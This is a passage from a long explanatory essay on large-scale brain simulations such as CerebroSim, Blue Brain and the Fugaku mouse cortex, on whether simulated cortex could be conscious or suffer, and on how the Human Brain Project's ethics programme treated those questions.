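### How the activity compares with human brains

Feng's group plots the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels of the touch cortex, or about one in every 15 million neurons in the simulation. One plot is for a normal brain and the other is for a brain with epilepsy. The group describes the normal activity as steady and the epileptic activity as irregular and clustered. It gives no numerical comparison with recordings from people. It acknowledges an apparent mismatch between spiking simulations and fMRI signals, which it hopes to reduce with better models of how neural activity changes blood flow.

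CerebroSim is therefore a considerable achievement, but mostly in computing. Of the models discussed here, the Jülich hemisphere has the best evidence that it behaves like human cortex, and it has 1/25,000 as many neurons as CerebroSim. Similarly, the smaller of the rodent models had passed more tests.

### What a matching neuron count leaves out

Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, told *New Scientist* that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain", as Tangermann reports. Diesmann defended large simulations in separate remarks to the magazine, saying that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones".

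Some evidence supports Diesmann's view. When his colleagues enlarged their small cortical circuit to cover four by four millimetres, waves of activity began to travel across it, as they do in real cortex but had not in the original circuit. However, the larger version also had a new wiring rule that made distant neurons less likely to connect, so size may not be the only cause. Diesmann and Nowotny can also both be right, because an effect of this kind would appear in any large network with the right statistics, no matter whose brain it was supposed to represent.

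Nowotny thinks the individual state of a brain is missing, and CerebroSim has none below the level of a voxel. Changing its global random seed would produce 100 trillion different synapses, and the new brain would be as good as the old one by every standard the modellers applied. If each synapse in a living person were replaced with another drawn from the same distribution, the person would lose everything they had ever learned.

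The model has 19,968 voxels, so its table of connections between them has at most 400 million entries. That is roughly one measured number for every 250,000 synapses, and the random-number generator supplies the rest.

Scans do contain some information about individuals. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people, each fitted to that person's resting fMRI. In a test with 2,018 of them, the personal models matched the recorded activity 12% better on average than models fitted to a group, and did better for all but 19 people. The fitted excitability values also correlated weakly (0.27 on average) with each region's grey matter volume, which the fitting hadn't used. But these models divide the brain into 90 regions, each with hundreds of millions of neurons, so the fit can't determine what any one neuron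 does.

Random wiring might be enough to simulate a generic piece of human cortex, but its statistics would still have to be right. CerebroSim takes its local circuit from a standard design rather than from measurements in each region. To simulate a brain that can see, speak or remember, modellers would have to copy learned synapses from a person or train the model from scratch.

### Where the missing values might come from

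Zanichelli and colleagues call today's models "severely data-constrained". Modellers can't tell from wiring alone how strongly each synapse acts, so they want a wiring map and a record of activity from the same individual. Such pairs are extremely rare. Researchers have to record the activity while the animal is alive, then kill it, cut the brain into thin slices and image them. No one has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million cortical neurons, and they use calcium signals, which are slower than spikes.

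Even complete recordings might not determine a model's parameters, so Zanichelli's group thinks modellers also need experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and measure the effects. In animals, researchers can do this with light after altering the neurons' genes, but they can't do it throughout a healthy person's brain.

Cost is another obstacle. Recent work on young zebrafish cut the cost of mapping a neuron to about $100, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm brain. At $100 each, mapping the 16 billion neurons in a human neocortex would cost $1.6 trillion, and human neurons are much larger and harder to trace than zebrafish neurons.

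In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding most of the recording by training a machine-learning system to predict how synapses and pieces of neurons behave from very fine images of them. They call the system a compiler, after the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. The images would show the cells' shapes and connections, and also where different molecules are, because two synapses that look alike can behave differently. For each synapse and piece of neuron, the system would produce a range of likely values for quantities such as conductance, speed and plasticity, which a simulator could then use.

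The training data would come from tissue that researchers had stimulated and recorded, then imaged. Kording and colleagues estimate that they need data on hundreds of classes of synapse, each under several conditions, and no such collection exists. But they would not need recordings from every circuit they wanted to model, because once the system had learned how the parts behave, it could be applied to any brain with a good enough map. This matters because the cost of imaging is falling much faster than the amount of data from electrical recordings is growing. That amount doubles only about every seven years.

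This plan answers Nowotny better than the others discussed here. If it worked on human tissue, it would supply species data and individual state together, since the values would come from the synapses of one brain. Two difficulties directly affect the step from rodents to humans. The system could only read a dead brain, and Kording's group lists differences between species among the challenges for the method, so a system trained on mice might misjudge human synapses. The group suggests starting with the retina, where the input is light and the output is spikes, and with the worm *C. elegans*. It accepts that the programme fails if the method fails on the retina.

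Stanford University plans to study living people instead. Through the Stanford Digital Brain Project, launched on 2 November 2026, it plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are paying for the project, but Stanford has not disclosed how much. In the first of ten rounds of experiments, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced.

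Each person will do this in two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine locates activity to within about a millimetre but blurs its timing. A wearable helmet that measures the magnetic fields of active neurons times activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. Chan (2026) reported on 11 November, in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, that the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants.

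The team intends to train a large artificial neural network on the results. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) makes the bold proposal that a model trained to match both kinds of scan and people's behaviour would have finer resolution than either scanner, perhaps rivalling electrodes inside the brain. Stanford University's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (2025) describes an encouraging precedent, a network trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice as they watched action films. It predicted how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos, and with a little extra training it could imitate a particular mouse.

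But the mouse network learned from recordings of single neurons, and a cubic millimetre of human frontal cortex contains about 36,000. At that density, the neocortex fills some 440,000 voxels of a cubic millimetre. Each person would spend about 140 hours being scanned, or 504,000 seconds. If every one of those hours were MRI, with one measurement per voxel per second, the total would be

$$440{,}000 \times 504{,}000 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{11}$$

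measurements, or one for every 740 synapses in the neocortex. Neighbouring measurements also largely repeat one another, so the useful number is much lower. The project may well produce a network that predicts a person's scans and behaviour. That would be a simulation in the strict sense and not an emulation. Its artificial units would not correspond to particular neurons, so nobody could read synaptic strengths off them and put them into a model like CerebroSim.

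## Whether simulated human tissue could be harmed

Nobody can harm a simulated storm, because nothing that happens to it is good or bad for it. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher with a background in computational neuroscience who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks simulated brains may be different. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposed a rule for how to treat them. He wrote it for emulations of whole brains, so applying it to a block of rat tissue or a cortex without the rest of the brain takes some work.

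### The principle of assuming the most

Sandberg's rule is to assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* By this rule, if it is wrong to pinch a rat's tail for no good reason, it is also wrong to pinch an emulated rat's tail. Evidence can override the assumption, and Sandberg gives two examples in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. Electrical activity unlike a real animal's would suggest that the model isn't close to the original. Activity like an epileptic seizure would suggest that the model probably isn't conscious, although he thinks a model capable of that is getting closer to something worrisome.

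His main argument is caution. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he predicted that people won't agree on whether software can suffer and will have no easy way to prove it, so it is better to be safe than sorry. In terms of costs, a precaution is worth taking when

$$p\,H > C$$

where *p* is the probability that the model can suffer, *H* is the harm if it does, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. This supports a good deal of caution when precautions are cheap, but it supports less than Sandberg's rule. Someone who gives a model a 1% chance of being able to suffer should, by this reasoning, give its pain a hundredth of the weight of a real rat's. The rule would have them treat the two alike. The difference hardly matters for cheap measures, but it matters a lot for expensive ones.

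Sandberg's second argument applies even if the model feels nothing. He writes that someone who pinches a simulated tail has the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one. Sloat, in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, quotes his summary of theories that hold cruelty to animals is wrong only because of its effect on people. The argument has some force for an emulated rat that squeals and runs away, but very little for a cortex shown on a screen as a plot of spikes, since changing the input to a plot takes no cruelty.

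He doesn't extend his concern to every network. He told Live Science that he once switched off his office computer and wondered whether he had killed the neural network running on it. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was squashing by walking across the floor, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about.

### Painkillers for a simulation

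Sandberg concludes that modellers need to "safeguard against software suffering", according to *Can software suffer?* (2014), a release from the journal's publisher. He has suggested virtual painkillers several times. A modeller could leave out the signals that correspond to pain, which he thinks would work much better than any real drug, or build the model without pain systems. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on his 2013 talk, adds that modellers should give virtual animals a good quality of life, which might require less boring virtual worlds, and consider when it is right to end an emulation's life.

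These measures take little effort, but they are limited. Removing pain signals would not prevent other kinds of suffering, such as fear. Someone who built the model to study chronic pain couldn't use the painkiller at all. Virtual animals also can't spare real ones immediately. Sandberg pointed out in his talk that researchers would first need accurate simulations, which would probably require experiments on living animals.

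### From a rat block to a human cortex

Applying the rule requires an original to compare the model with. For Blue Brain's 2015 block, the original is a small piece of rat cortex, like the slices that Markram's group recorded from. Neuroscientists worry about the rat a slice came from, not about the slice itself. This case is therefore easy to decide, because under the rule a model of the slice needs no more protection than the slice does.

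The simulated mouse cortex on Fugaku is a harder case. One could call it a model of a mouse, in which case the standards for living mice apply, or a model of a mouse cortex cut out of its brain, for which there is no settled practice. The exception for contrary evidence doesn't help much, because the team's announcement reported no comparison with recordings from live mice. Taken literally, the rule protects this model until someone shows that it is a poor one, which is odd but gives modellers a reason to test their work.

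Sandberg's measures would also change nothing in this model, because its builders have already left out everything he would ask them to, for reasons unrelated to preventing suffering. The model has no body and no nerves that could carry a pain signal, and it accepts only a constant current as input.

Following the rule for a human cortex could take a great deal of computing. Sandberg told Live Science that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human, and that early scans may be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations. BioEdge quotes him as reasoning that if we may not switch off a person in some condition, we may not switch off an emulation in the same condition. He worries that laboratories could then end up with many emulated "patients" who need a lot of computing and have no realistic chance of a cure. At 34 hours of computing per simulated second, a machine as fast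 as Fugaku would have to run for a year to simulate about four minutes of one such patient's life.

The same figure limits how much suffering a detailed human simulation could contain for now. But the slowness is no reason to think that any suffering would be less painful, because if all the simulated cells are slowed equally, nothing inside the simulation could detect the delay.

The rule also doesn't account for degrees of accuracy. Treating CerebroSim, with its point neurons and random synapses, as a person would be absurd. It would be much harder to decide how to treat a model with the right cells, half the right ion channels and guessed wiring.

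### Whether the right organisation is enough

Sandberg admits that his work on brain emulation depends on assumptions that may be false. Chomanski (2022) quotes Sandberg's list of them in *Sims and Vulnerability*. It includes physicalism (the mind is physical), functionalism (mental states are defined by what they do) and "non-organicism" (a mind doesn't need living matter). Sandberg sees brain emulation partly as a way to test these assumptions.

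Chomanski also quotes an argument that Tyler Bancroft made in 2013. Neuroscientists generally accept that the brain produces consciousness. Brain cells obey the laws of physics, so equations can describe them to any desired precision, and a computer can solve those equations. Bancroft concludes that we have to consider that a simulated brain might be conscious. The argument makes it plausible that a computer could predict everything a brain does. But a computer could also predict everything a stomach does without digesting anything, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think that consciousness differs from digestion in this respect.

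For functionalists, the difference is that consciousness is a matter of organisation. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to define the kind of organisation that would count. In earlier work they had defined a system's state by everything it would go on to do. If a system in state *x* receives a sequence of inputs *w*, its output is

$$b_x(w) = o\big(\delta^*(x, w)\big)$$

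where *δ\**(*x*, *w*) is the state in which the inputs leave the system and *o* gives the output for that state. Two states *x* and *y* are the same if *b<sub>x</sub>*(*w*) = *b<sub>y</sub>*(*w*) for every possible *w*.

Kanai and Ma now think this is too loose, because a gigantic lookup table that listed the right output for every history of inputs would have the same states as a brain. They therefore say that two systems match only if interfering with an internal part of one changes its other parts in the same way as in the other system. The states must also be real divisions in the machine that affect what it does next, not labels applied by an observer. They conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, then any system organised that way is conscious, even if somebody calls it a simulation.

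Low-abstraction models do fairly well by this standard. Blue Brain's block stores a dendrite's voltage as a number in memory, and changing that number changes what the cell does and then what its neighbours do, much as in tissue. The artificial network that Aizenbud's group trained to copy a human neuron does badly, because its units don't correspond to parts of the cell. Stanford's planned digital twin would also do badly, however well it predicted a person's scans. For a functionalist of this sort, a block of detailed tissue that can't do anything may be a more serious candidate for consciousness than a network that imitates a person.

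Others think that living tissue is necessary. Chomanski cites Eric Mandelbaum, who argued in 2022 that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form, and that the brain's hardware might be essential to it. If so, an emulation would have to copy the brain well below the level of the neuron to have any chance of being conscious. Kanai and Ma list other possible requirements that a digital computer would lack, such as the brain's metabolism or its electromagnetic field. There is no good evidence yet that consciousness requires any of these, but nobody has shown that organisation is enough, either.

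Integrated information theory rules out more. According to this theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately, a quantity called Φ (phi). Kanai and Ma describe a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues that a computer that stores its programs in memory, as nearly all do, could reproduce another system's behaviour perfectly without having its experiences. The computer's circuits are the same whether it simulates a cortex or runs a spreadsheet, so under this theory a more accurate simulation wouldn't make it conscious. But a chip whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do might be conscious, even if it ran a cruder model.

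Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must name the relevant structure it lacks. Proponents of integrated information theory can name one, so the argument doesn't refute their theory. If the theory is right, no run on Fugaku or LineShine could hurt anyone. But it is one disputed theory among several, and dropping every precaution would require a lot of confidence in it.

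The Blue Brain Project says in its FAQ that nobody can tell whether a digital human brain would be conscious, because nobody knows what consciousness requires. It says that if consciousness depends on every interaction between atoms, simulating it is decades or centuries away, but if the basic interactions between neurons are enough, one might begin to see "something that would look like consciousness". The project adds that simulating consciousness isn't the same as consciousness itself, and would mostly be useful for studying how consciousness arises.

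The first part of this answer is sensible, but the last part contradicts it. If nobody knows what consciousness requires, the project can't know that a simulation would lack it. The project also stresses that it never aimed to simulate consciousness, but a model could suffer whether or not anyone meant it to.

### Cortex without the rest of the brain

All the rodent models described so far simulate only the cortex. They lack a working thalamus and the brainstem that keeps the cortex awake. So even a functionalist has to ask whether cortex on its own can feel anything. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) asks this about living tissue. It defines an island of awareness as a conscious system that receives nothing from the senses and can't express anything through movement.

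People can have experiences while cut off from the world, as they do when they dream. Ketamine can block sensation well enough for surgeons to operate while the patient has vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, patients can lose all movement and much of their sensation, and some later recall having been vividly conscious. A simulated cortex's lack of a body is therefore weak evidence that it feels nothing. However, all these people had a body and a history of contact with the world, and consciousness may need that history even if it can survive a break in contact.

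Bayne and colleagues also mention that stimulating the cortex directly can produce sights, sounds, touches and sensations from inside the body, without signals from the usual pathways below it. This is a problem for virtual painkillers, because leaving out the nerves that carry pain may not be enough if activity within the cortex can produce an unpleasant sensation by itself.

Their most useful distinction is between two ways the brainstem and thalamus could "enable" consciousness, as everyone agrees they do. They might only cause the cortex to enter the right state, as lightning causes a forest fire, in which case something else, such as electrical stimulation, could do the same job. Or their activity might be part of what consciousness consists of, in which case no substitute would work. The answer could differ from one structure to another. The brainstem might only be a cause, while parts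 of the thalamus that connect distant areas of cortex might be indispensable.

The distinction between a cause of consciousness and a component of it matters more for simulations than for living tissue, because modellers routinely supply substitutes for missing input, such as the noise that Isbister and colleagues inject into their rat model. If the lower structures are only a cause, a simulated cortex might need only a substitute of roughly this kind in their place. If they are a component, no setting of the noise would make the model conscious.

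Theories of consciousness disagree about whether isolated tissue could be conscious, just as they do about computers. The middle column below follows Bayne and colleagues for every theory except the living-tissue view. The right-hand column assumes, as functionalists do, that the first two theories are about organisation.

| What consciousness requires | Isolated living cortex | Accurate simulation of it on an ordinary computer |
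|---|---|---|
| Activity that suddenly spreads across frontal and parietal areas (global workspace) | Conscious if this happens | Conscious if this happens |
| A system that represents the brain's own states (higher-order theories) | Conscious if the system is active | Conscious if the system is active |
| Integrated information | Conscious to a degree set by Φ | Not conscious |
| Living tissue | Possibly conscious | Not conscious |
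| Continuing exchange with a body and surroundings | Not conscious | Not conscious |

The rodent models differ on the first row. Both Blue Brain models cover only touch cortex, so the kind of spread that the workspace theory requires can't occur in them. The Fugaku model covers the whole cortex, so that spread could in principle occur there.

Surgeons have created living examples of isolated human cortex. In a hemispherotomy, a treatment for severe childhood epilepsy, they cut the connections of the diseased half of the cortex but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The other half keeps working, and the children are plainly conscious. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) used functional MRI and found signs of a lower level of consciousness in the isolated half. A later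 study of more patients found that the usual networks of the resting brain were still present in the isolated half, and suggested that it might be an island of awareness. But these networks can also persist in coma, anaesthesia and deep sleep, so they are weak evidence of awareness.

Electrical recordings are more informative. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared recordings from the scalps of ten awake children before and after surgery. Bayne, Seth and Massimini were part of the group. In seven of the children, surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere, and in three a large part of one. The group measured how the power *P* of the brain waves falls as their frequency *f* rises, by fitting

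$$\log P(f) = c + \beta \log f$$

between 0.5 and 20 cycles per second, where *c* is a constant. The slope *β*, called the spectral exponent, is more negative when slow waves dominate, and it tracks the level of consciousness well in sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury. It also gives the right answer for people who dream under ketamine, who are conscious but cut off.

After surgery, slow waves of less than two cycles per second dominated the isolated cortex, and its exponent fell to values typical of deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state, while the connected half looked awake. The pattern was still present years later. Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. This is the best available evidence on whether human cortex can feel anything on its own, and it suggests that it can't. The question remains open, though,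 because the evidence comes from ten children whose isolated tissue was already diseased, and because people sometimes report experiences from deep sleep.

The finding applies less well to simulations. Blue Brain's virtual slice switched from slow bursts to irregular firing when its calcium level fell. A modeller can therefore take simulated cortex out of a sleep-like rhythm by changing one number, and no one has done the same for an isolated human hemisphere. Irregular firing is not the same as being awake, but a model need not produce the slow waves that make the surgical cases reassuring.

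Bayne and colleagues suggest another way to look for awareness, which is to give the cortex a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of the response, because complex responses go with consciousness in people. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, questioned whether such a measure would reveal awareness in an island or only complexity, since researchers have validated it in people and animals whose awareness they could check in other ways. The test would be easy in a simulation, because the modeller can stimulate any cell and record them all. But a defender of integrated information theory would accept the score and still say the computer felt nothing.

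Children with hydranencephaly are born with very little cortex, and fluid fills most of the space where it should be. The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in 2007 that some of these children are conscious, because they smile, laugh and respond to familiar people. He also argued that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of experience. Sceptics can reply that the children often have some remnants of cortex, and that smiling doesn't prove that they feel anything. If Merker is right, cortex isn't necessary for suffering. That wouldn't show that cortex alone can't suffer, but together with the surgical recordings it would make a cortex-only simulation less likely to suffer than a cruder model of a whole brain.

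Adding a body would make a simulation more worrying. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a debate about how good an emulation's body has to be. One view is that a brain's learned abilities may depend on the particular body it grew up with. Another is that a rough body may be enough if it lets the brain act on its surroundings and sense the results, and if the brain can adapt. If a rough body is enough, the step from isolated tissue to something that acts and senses could be fairly small once the model can learn.

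### What being human adds

A cubic millimetre of simulated human cortex has no obviously stronger claim to protection than the same volume of simulated rat cortex. If neither simulation feels anything, human parameters don't give the human one interests. The human model does raise extra concerns about what a larger version could become and about the people who supplied the data.

The largest concern is that the model might be a person, with plans and memories as well as pains. Sandberg thinks a human emulation would also be the first that could help settle whether software can suffer, because we could ask it whether it was conscious and in pain. A cortex that had never learned to speak couldn't answer, though. Sandberg doesn't think reasoning alone can decide the question, and says we have to build these systems. This is hard to reconcile with "better safe than sorry", because we would have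 to run the experiment that calls for the most care to learn whether care is needed.

Such a person would be unusually easy to hurt. Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability in which B is vulnerable to A if B needs something to flourish, can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. An emulation needs electricity and a computer to exist. Anyone with access to the machine could erase it, alter its moods or copy it without its noticing. Small children are similarly dependent but grow out of it, while an emulation with an adult mind might never do so.

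Chomanski doesn't think this makes it always wrong to create an emulation. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, on condition that one man holds a remote control that can kill the child or change its personality. Accepting would be fine if the man and everyone else could be relied on to act justly, but monstrous in a world of sadists. Whether creating an emulation is permissible therefore depends on what other people are likely to do to it, which is why Chomanski looks to institutions for protection.

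Copying would multiply any harm. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that software can be copied exactly, quickly and easily if hardware is available. Hardware is a major limit for a detailed human cortex, since a single copy would need more memory than Fugaku has. Once the hardware is cheap, someone could run the same unhappy state thousands of times.

Deletion is harder to judge. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad for several connected reasons: it may involve suffering, and it permanently ends a being's experience and identity. In software, these harms can occur separately. An emulation restored from yesterday's backup loses a day, which seems much less bad than dying. He leaves open whether an emulated person could volunteer for a lethal experiment on the understanding that a backup would replace the copy that suffered, although restoring the backup would not undo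 that suffering.

Kanari and colleagues' human network uses the shapes of cells donated by patients. These shapes contain no information about what the patients remembered or believed, so a model built from them doesn't copy anybody. A patient might still object to their neurons becoming part of a simulated cortex, and might never have imagined such a use when they agreed to research. Donors would also find it very hard to withdraw, since the group has put its data online.

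A whole-brain scan differs because it could capture the person's individual state. Such a detailed scan would probably destroy the brain, and Live Science compares the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The donor would be consenting on behalf of someone who would wake up with the donor's memories without having agreed to it. People would also dispute who owned the scan.

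### A human cortex that is nobody in particular

The human model that someone could build soonest would have human cell shapes and randomly drawn synapses, but no individual state. Most concerns about persons don't apply to it, since it would have no memories to expose and wouldn't resemble any donor. If its synapses never changed, as in CerebroSim, rerunning the program from the same seed would recreate exactly the same cortex, so anything lost by deleting it could be restored.

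A simulated cortex might still suffer without memories or learning, since newborn babies have learned very little and can feel pain. But genes and months of activity in the womb have shaped the connections in a baby's brain, which also has a brainstem and a body. A simulated cortex whose connections are drawn at random from the right distributions has had none of this, so it is more likely to produce lifelike noise than an experience.

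In the closest published case, which is fictional, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation whose starting parameters are averages over the brain scans of thousands of volunteers (*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*). At first her processing is so incoherent that it would be a stretch to say she has beliefs or desires, and it is unclear whether she can be conscious. Her makers keep adjusting her, and after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she is in something like a dream or psychosis, with scraps of sensation and emotion. After another million years or so, she can think clearly. Bradley and Saad argue that much of what her makers do to her is gravely wrong.

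Emma becomes somebody only through the adjusting. The middle stage is the most troubling for anyone working on a generic human cortex, because she may already be able to suffer but can't yet tell anyone. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who favours a ban on research into artificial consciousness, warned in 2003 that the first conscious machines would probably have severe mental deficits, would feel them, and would have no one to represent them on an ethics committee.

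None of today's human-scale models is on that path. CerebroSim can't learn, and a detailed human cortex would run far too slowly to simulate even a day. Nobody chose these limits as safeguards. A team could probably try to get a generic cortex to start learning now, using point neurons on LineShine.

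## How the Human Brain Project handled the ethics of simulation

The Human Brain Project, a European research programme that ran from October 2013 to September 2023, set out to simulate a human brain and funded its own ethics programme from the start. This makes it a good case for studying whether ethicists inside a project can limit what its modellers build.

### The plan to simulate a human brain

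In June 2012 the project was one of six competing for up to €1 billion of European Union money over ten years. Markram (2012) argued in *Scientific American* that all mammal brains follow common rules, with variations between species. His team would model a rodent brain first, then use it as a "starting template" for a human one, adding detail after detail. A chart with the article gave 2014 as the date for the complete rodent brain model and 2023 for the human one. This plan is close to converting a rodent model into a human one, although "detail after detail" suggests far more work than changing a few parameters.

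Markram wanted researchers to test drugs on the simulated brain and switch off its virtual genes. The model would have to behave like a healthy brain and later get sick as a real one does. The "litmus test" would come when the team connected it to a virtual body in a realistic environment and taught it skills. A simulated human brain that learns, has a body and is deliberately made depressed is about the most worrying simulation one could propose under Sandberg's rule. Yet Markram doesn't mention suffering. In his short passage on ethics, he asks only whether it would be responsible to build a brain with more cortical columns than a human has, or one that combined humanlike intelligence with a computer's speed at arithmetic.

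The European Commission chose the project in January 2013. How much of it was about simulating a human brain is disputed. Destexhe, a founding member of the project, estimates in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* (2021) that the detailed human simulation made up perhaps 10% of the planned budget and effort. He blames the confusion on journalists and critics who hadn't read the plan. But Markram had called a complete simulation of the human brain the goal, and in 2015 the project's own researchers still put simulating the mouse brain, "and ultimately the human brain", first in a list of twelve objectives (Rose, Aicardi and Reinsborough, 2015, *Foresight report on Future Neuroscience*).

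### How the plan ended

In March 2014 the project's three directors, including Markram, decided to remove its cognitive neuroscience section, against the wishes of nearly half the project. On 7 July hundreds of neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter demanding changes to the project's management and scientific focus. More than 250 of them threatened a boycott, according to Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*. The Commission's reviewers then asked for reforms, and a separate mediation process reached much the same conclusions in March 2015.

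A larger board replaced the three directors, and an open call for new partners brought cognitive neuroscience back. Destexhe reports that the project abandoned the simulation of a human brain at the level of single cells, which Blue Brain kept as its goal. The project continued to simulate whole human brains, but with models that treat each small region as one population of neurons and can in some cases run on a laptop.

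The restructuring therefore ended the detailed human simulation's share of the budget, which was perhaps a tenth. Most of the money had always been meant for other things, including databases, brain atlases and new kinds of computer, and the project now concentrated on turning these into a shared research infrastructure. Rose and colleagues list the three areas in which the Commission wanted corrections, none of which concerned what a simulated brain might feel: links between the data, the theory and the computing platforms; a usable infrastructure; and better management.

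The project's later leaders also moved away from a rodent template. In *Linking Brain Structure, Activity, and Cognitive Function through Computation*, Amunts, DeFelipe and colleagues (2022) wrote that the brains of different species differ in organisation as well as scale.

### The ethics programme

Estimates of the ethics programme's share of the budget range from 3% to 5%. *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy* (Stahl and Bitsch, 2023) puts the project's core budget at more than €400 million, which would make the programme's share at least €12 million to €20 million. If Destexhe's figure of 10% for the detailed human simulation is right, the planners gave ethics about a third to a half as much. The project was unusual among large brain initiatives in making such a serious commitment to ethics from the beginning.

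The programme had four main parts. A Foresight Lab studied possible consequences of the research, a group of philosophers worked on concepts such as consciousness, and another team consulted the public. The fourth group, Ethics Support, helped researchers deal with ethical problems and comply with the law. It began as a response to compliance shortcomings in the project's first phase.

*The Human Brain Project* (Salles, Bjaalie and colleagues, 2019) describes several routes for raising a concern. Each scientific division had an Ethics Rapporteur, a researcher who watched for problems and talked to colleagues about them. The project also had a registration point for ethical, regulatory and social concerns, and an independent Ethics Advisory Board. Ethics Support paired board members with rapporteurs so that the outside experts knew what each division was doing. It also sent the leaders of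 all research tasks a questionnaire about compliance and followed up on their answers.

The European Commission did its own ethics screening of each successful proposal and could order audits or further reports. *Beyond Research Ethics* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2019) reports that outside reviewers sometimes examined the project two or three times a year.

Stahl and colleagues, who worked in Ethics Support, thought ordinary ethics review was too narrow for a project like this. They based their approach on discourse ethics, a theory associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in open discussion. So they set up discussions among scientists, ethicists, patients, officials and members of the public.

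The difficulty with this approach is that a simulation that could suffer probably couldn't take part in the discussion, even though the project's decisions would affect it more than anyone. Metzinger's worry about who would represent such a being applies here, because none of the programme's bodies had that job.

### What the programme published about conscious simulations

The programme issued three formal Opinions, which were meant to lead to action plans. They covered data protection and privacy (2017), military and other troubling uses of brain research (2018), and trust and transparency in artificial intelligence (2020). Research Professional News reported that the 2018 Opinion recommended stronger oversight of military and intelligence uses of neuroscience. None of the three dealt with the treatment of simulated brains.

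Individual members did write about the subject. Salles and colleagues argue that people could harm or wrong a machine that had the properties needed for moral status, even if they had no way of knowing it had them. They ask, without answering, at what level of complexity it would be better to assume that a machine has some moral status, and how much. They also suggest that if islands of consciousness can exist in damaged brains, a robot with only a partial or simplified brain model might have some form of sentience.

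This was a real possibility for the project, which had built a platform for connecting networks of spiking neurons to virtual and real robots. The networks were simple and the robots' behaviour was basic, but the platform could supply the body that Markram's plan called for.

The programme probably left the question of simulated minds unanswered for two reasons. The Foresight Lab chose to concentrate on problems that could come up during the project's lifetime, and a conscious simulation didn't seem to be one. The project also had urgent questions about patients' records, which it was already collecting and linking. Stahl and colleagues mention the possibility of a simulation becoming a person, but treat it as one of the project's more speculative ethical issues.

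At a conference reported by The McGill Daily, the neuroscientist Albert Gjedde asked Markram whether one would be allowed to turn off a simulated brain that had become conscious. Markram deferred the question, saying that the rights of a future simulation were "a topic in the ethics part" of the project. The newspaper's writer pointed out that experimenting on a conscious simulation without its consent would be as wrong as doing so on a person. Because the project wanted to experiment on its simulated brain, building a conscious one could have made those experiments impermissible.

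### Whether anyone could have stopped a simulation

Neither Salles and colleagues nor Stahl and colleagues describe a rule that would have required modellers to stop because a simulation might be conscious. The project had separate review processes for "model data" and for data from animals, patients and research volunteers. According to Salles and colleagues, these processes were meant to prevent harm from generating, analysing or sharing data and to set conditions for using it. They could protect a patient whose scan went into a model, but they wouldn't give modellers guidance on how to treat the model itself.

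The ethics bodies still had some indirect power. A modeller without proper consent for human data might have had to leave that data out, which could have changed or delayed a human simulation. The Commission controlled the money and had already forced the project to reorganise, so it could presumably have set conditions for a simulation too. But Stahl and colleagues list enforcement among their unsolved problems, including what sanctions might be needed if something serious happened.

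They also list the programme's effects. Engineers designed the medical database with privacy in mind, the project appointed a data protection officer, and researchers continued to discuss military uses and data governance. These are real achievements, but none of them changed a simulation. The project gave up only one major simulation, that of the detailed human brain, and it did so because of a dispute about management and scientific priorities.

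The Human Brain Project didn't come close to simulating a detailed human brain, and its simplified models gave little reason for concern about suffering. The ethics programme therefore never had anything to stop, and the case can't show whether the ethicists would have persuaded the modellers to stop a simulation. But after ten years of well-funded work, there was still no agreement on when the two groups should start discussing whether to stop one.

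### Dudai and Evers on the experienced brain

The most important challenge to the simulation plan from inside the ethics programme concerned realism. In October 2014, three months after the protest letter, the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai and the philosopher Kathinka Evers, who led the programme, published *To Simulate or Not to Simulate* in the journal *Neuron* (Dudai and Evers, 2014). They asked what a simulation is and what scientists should expect from one.

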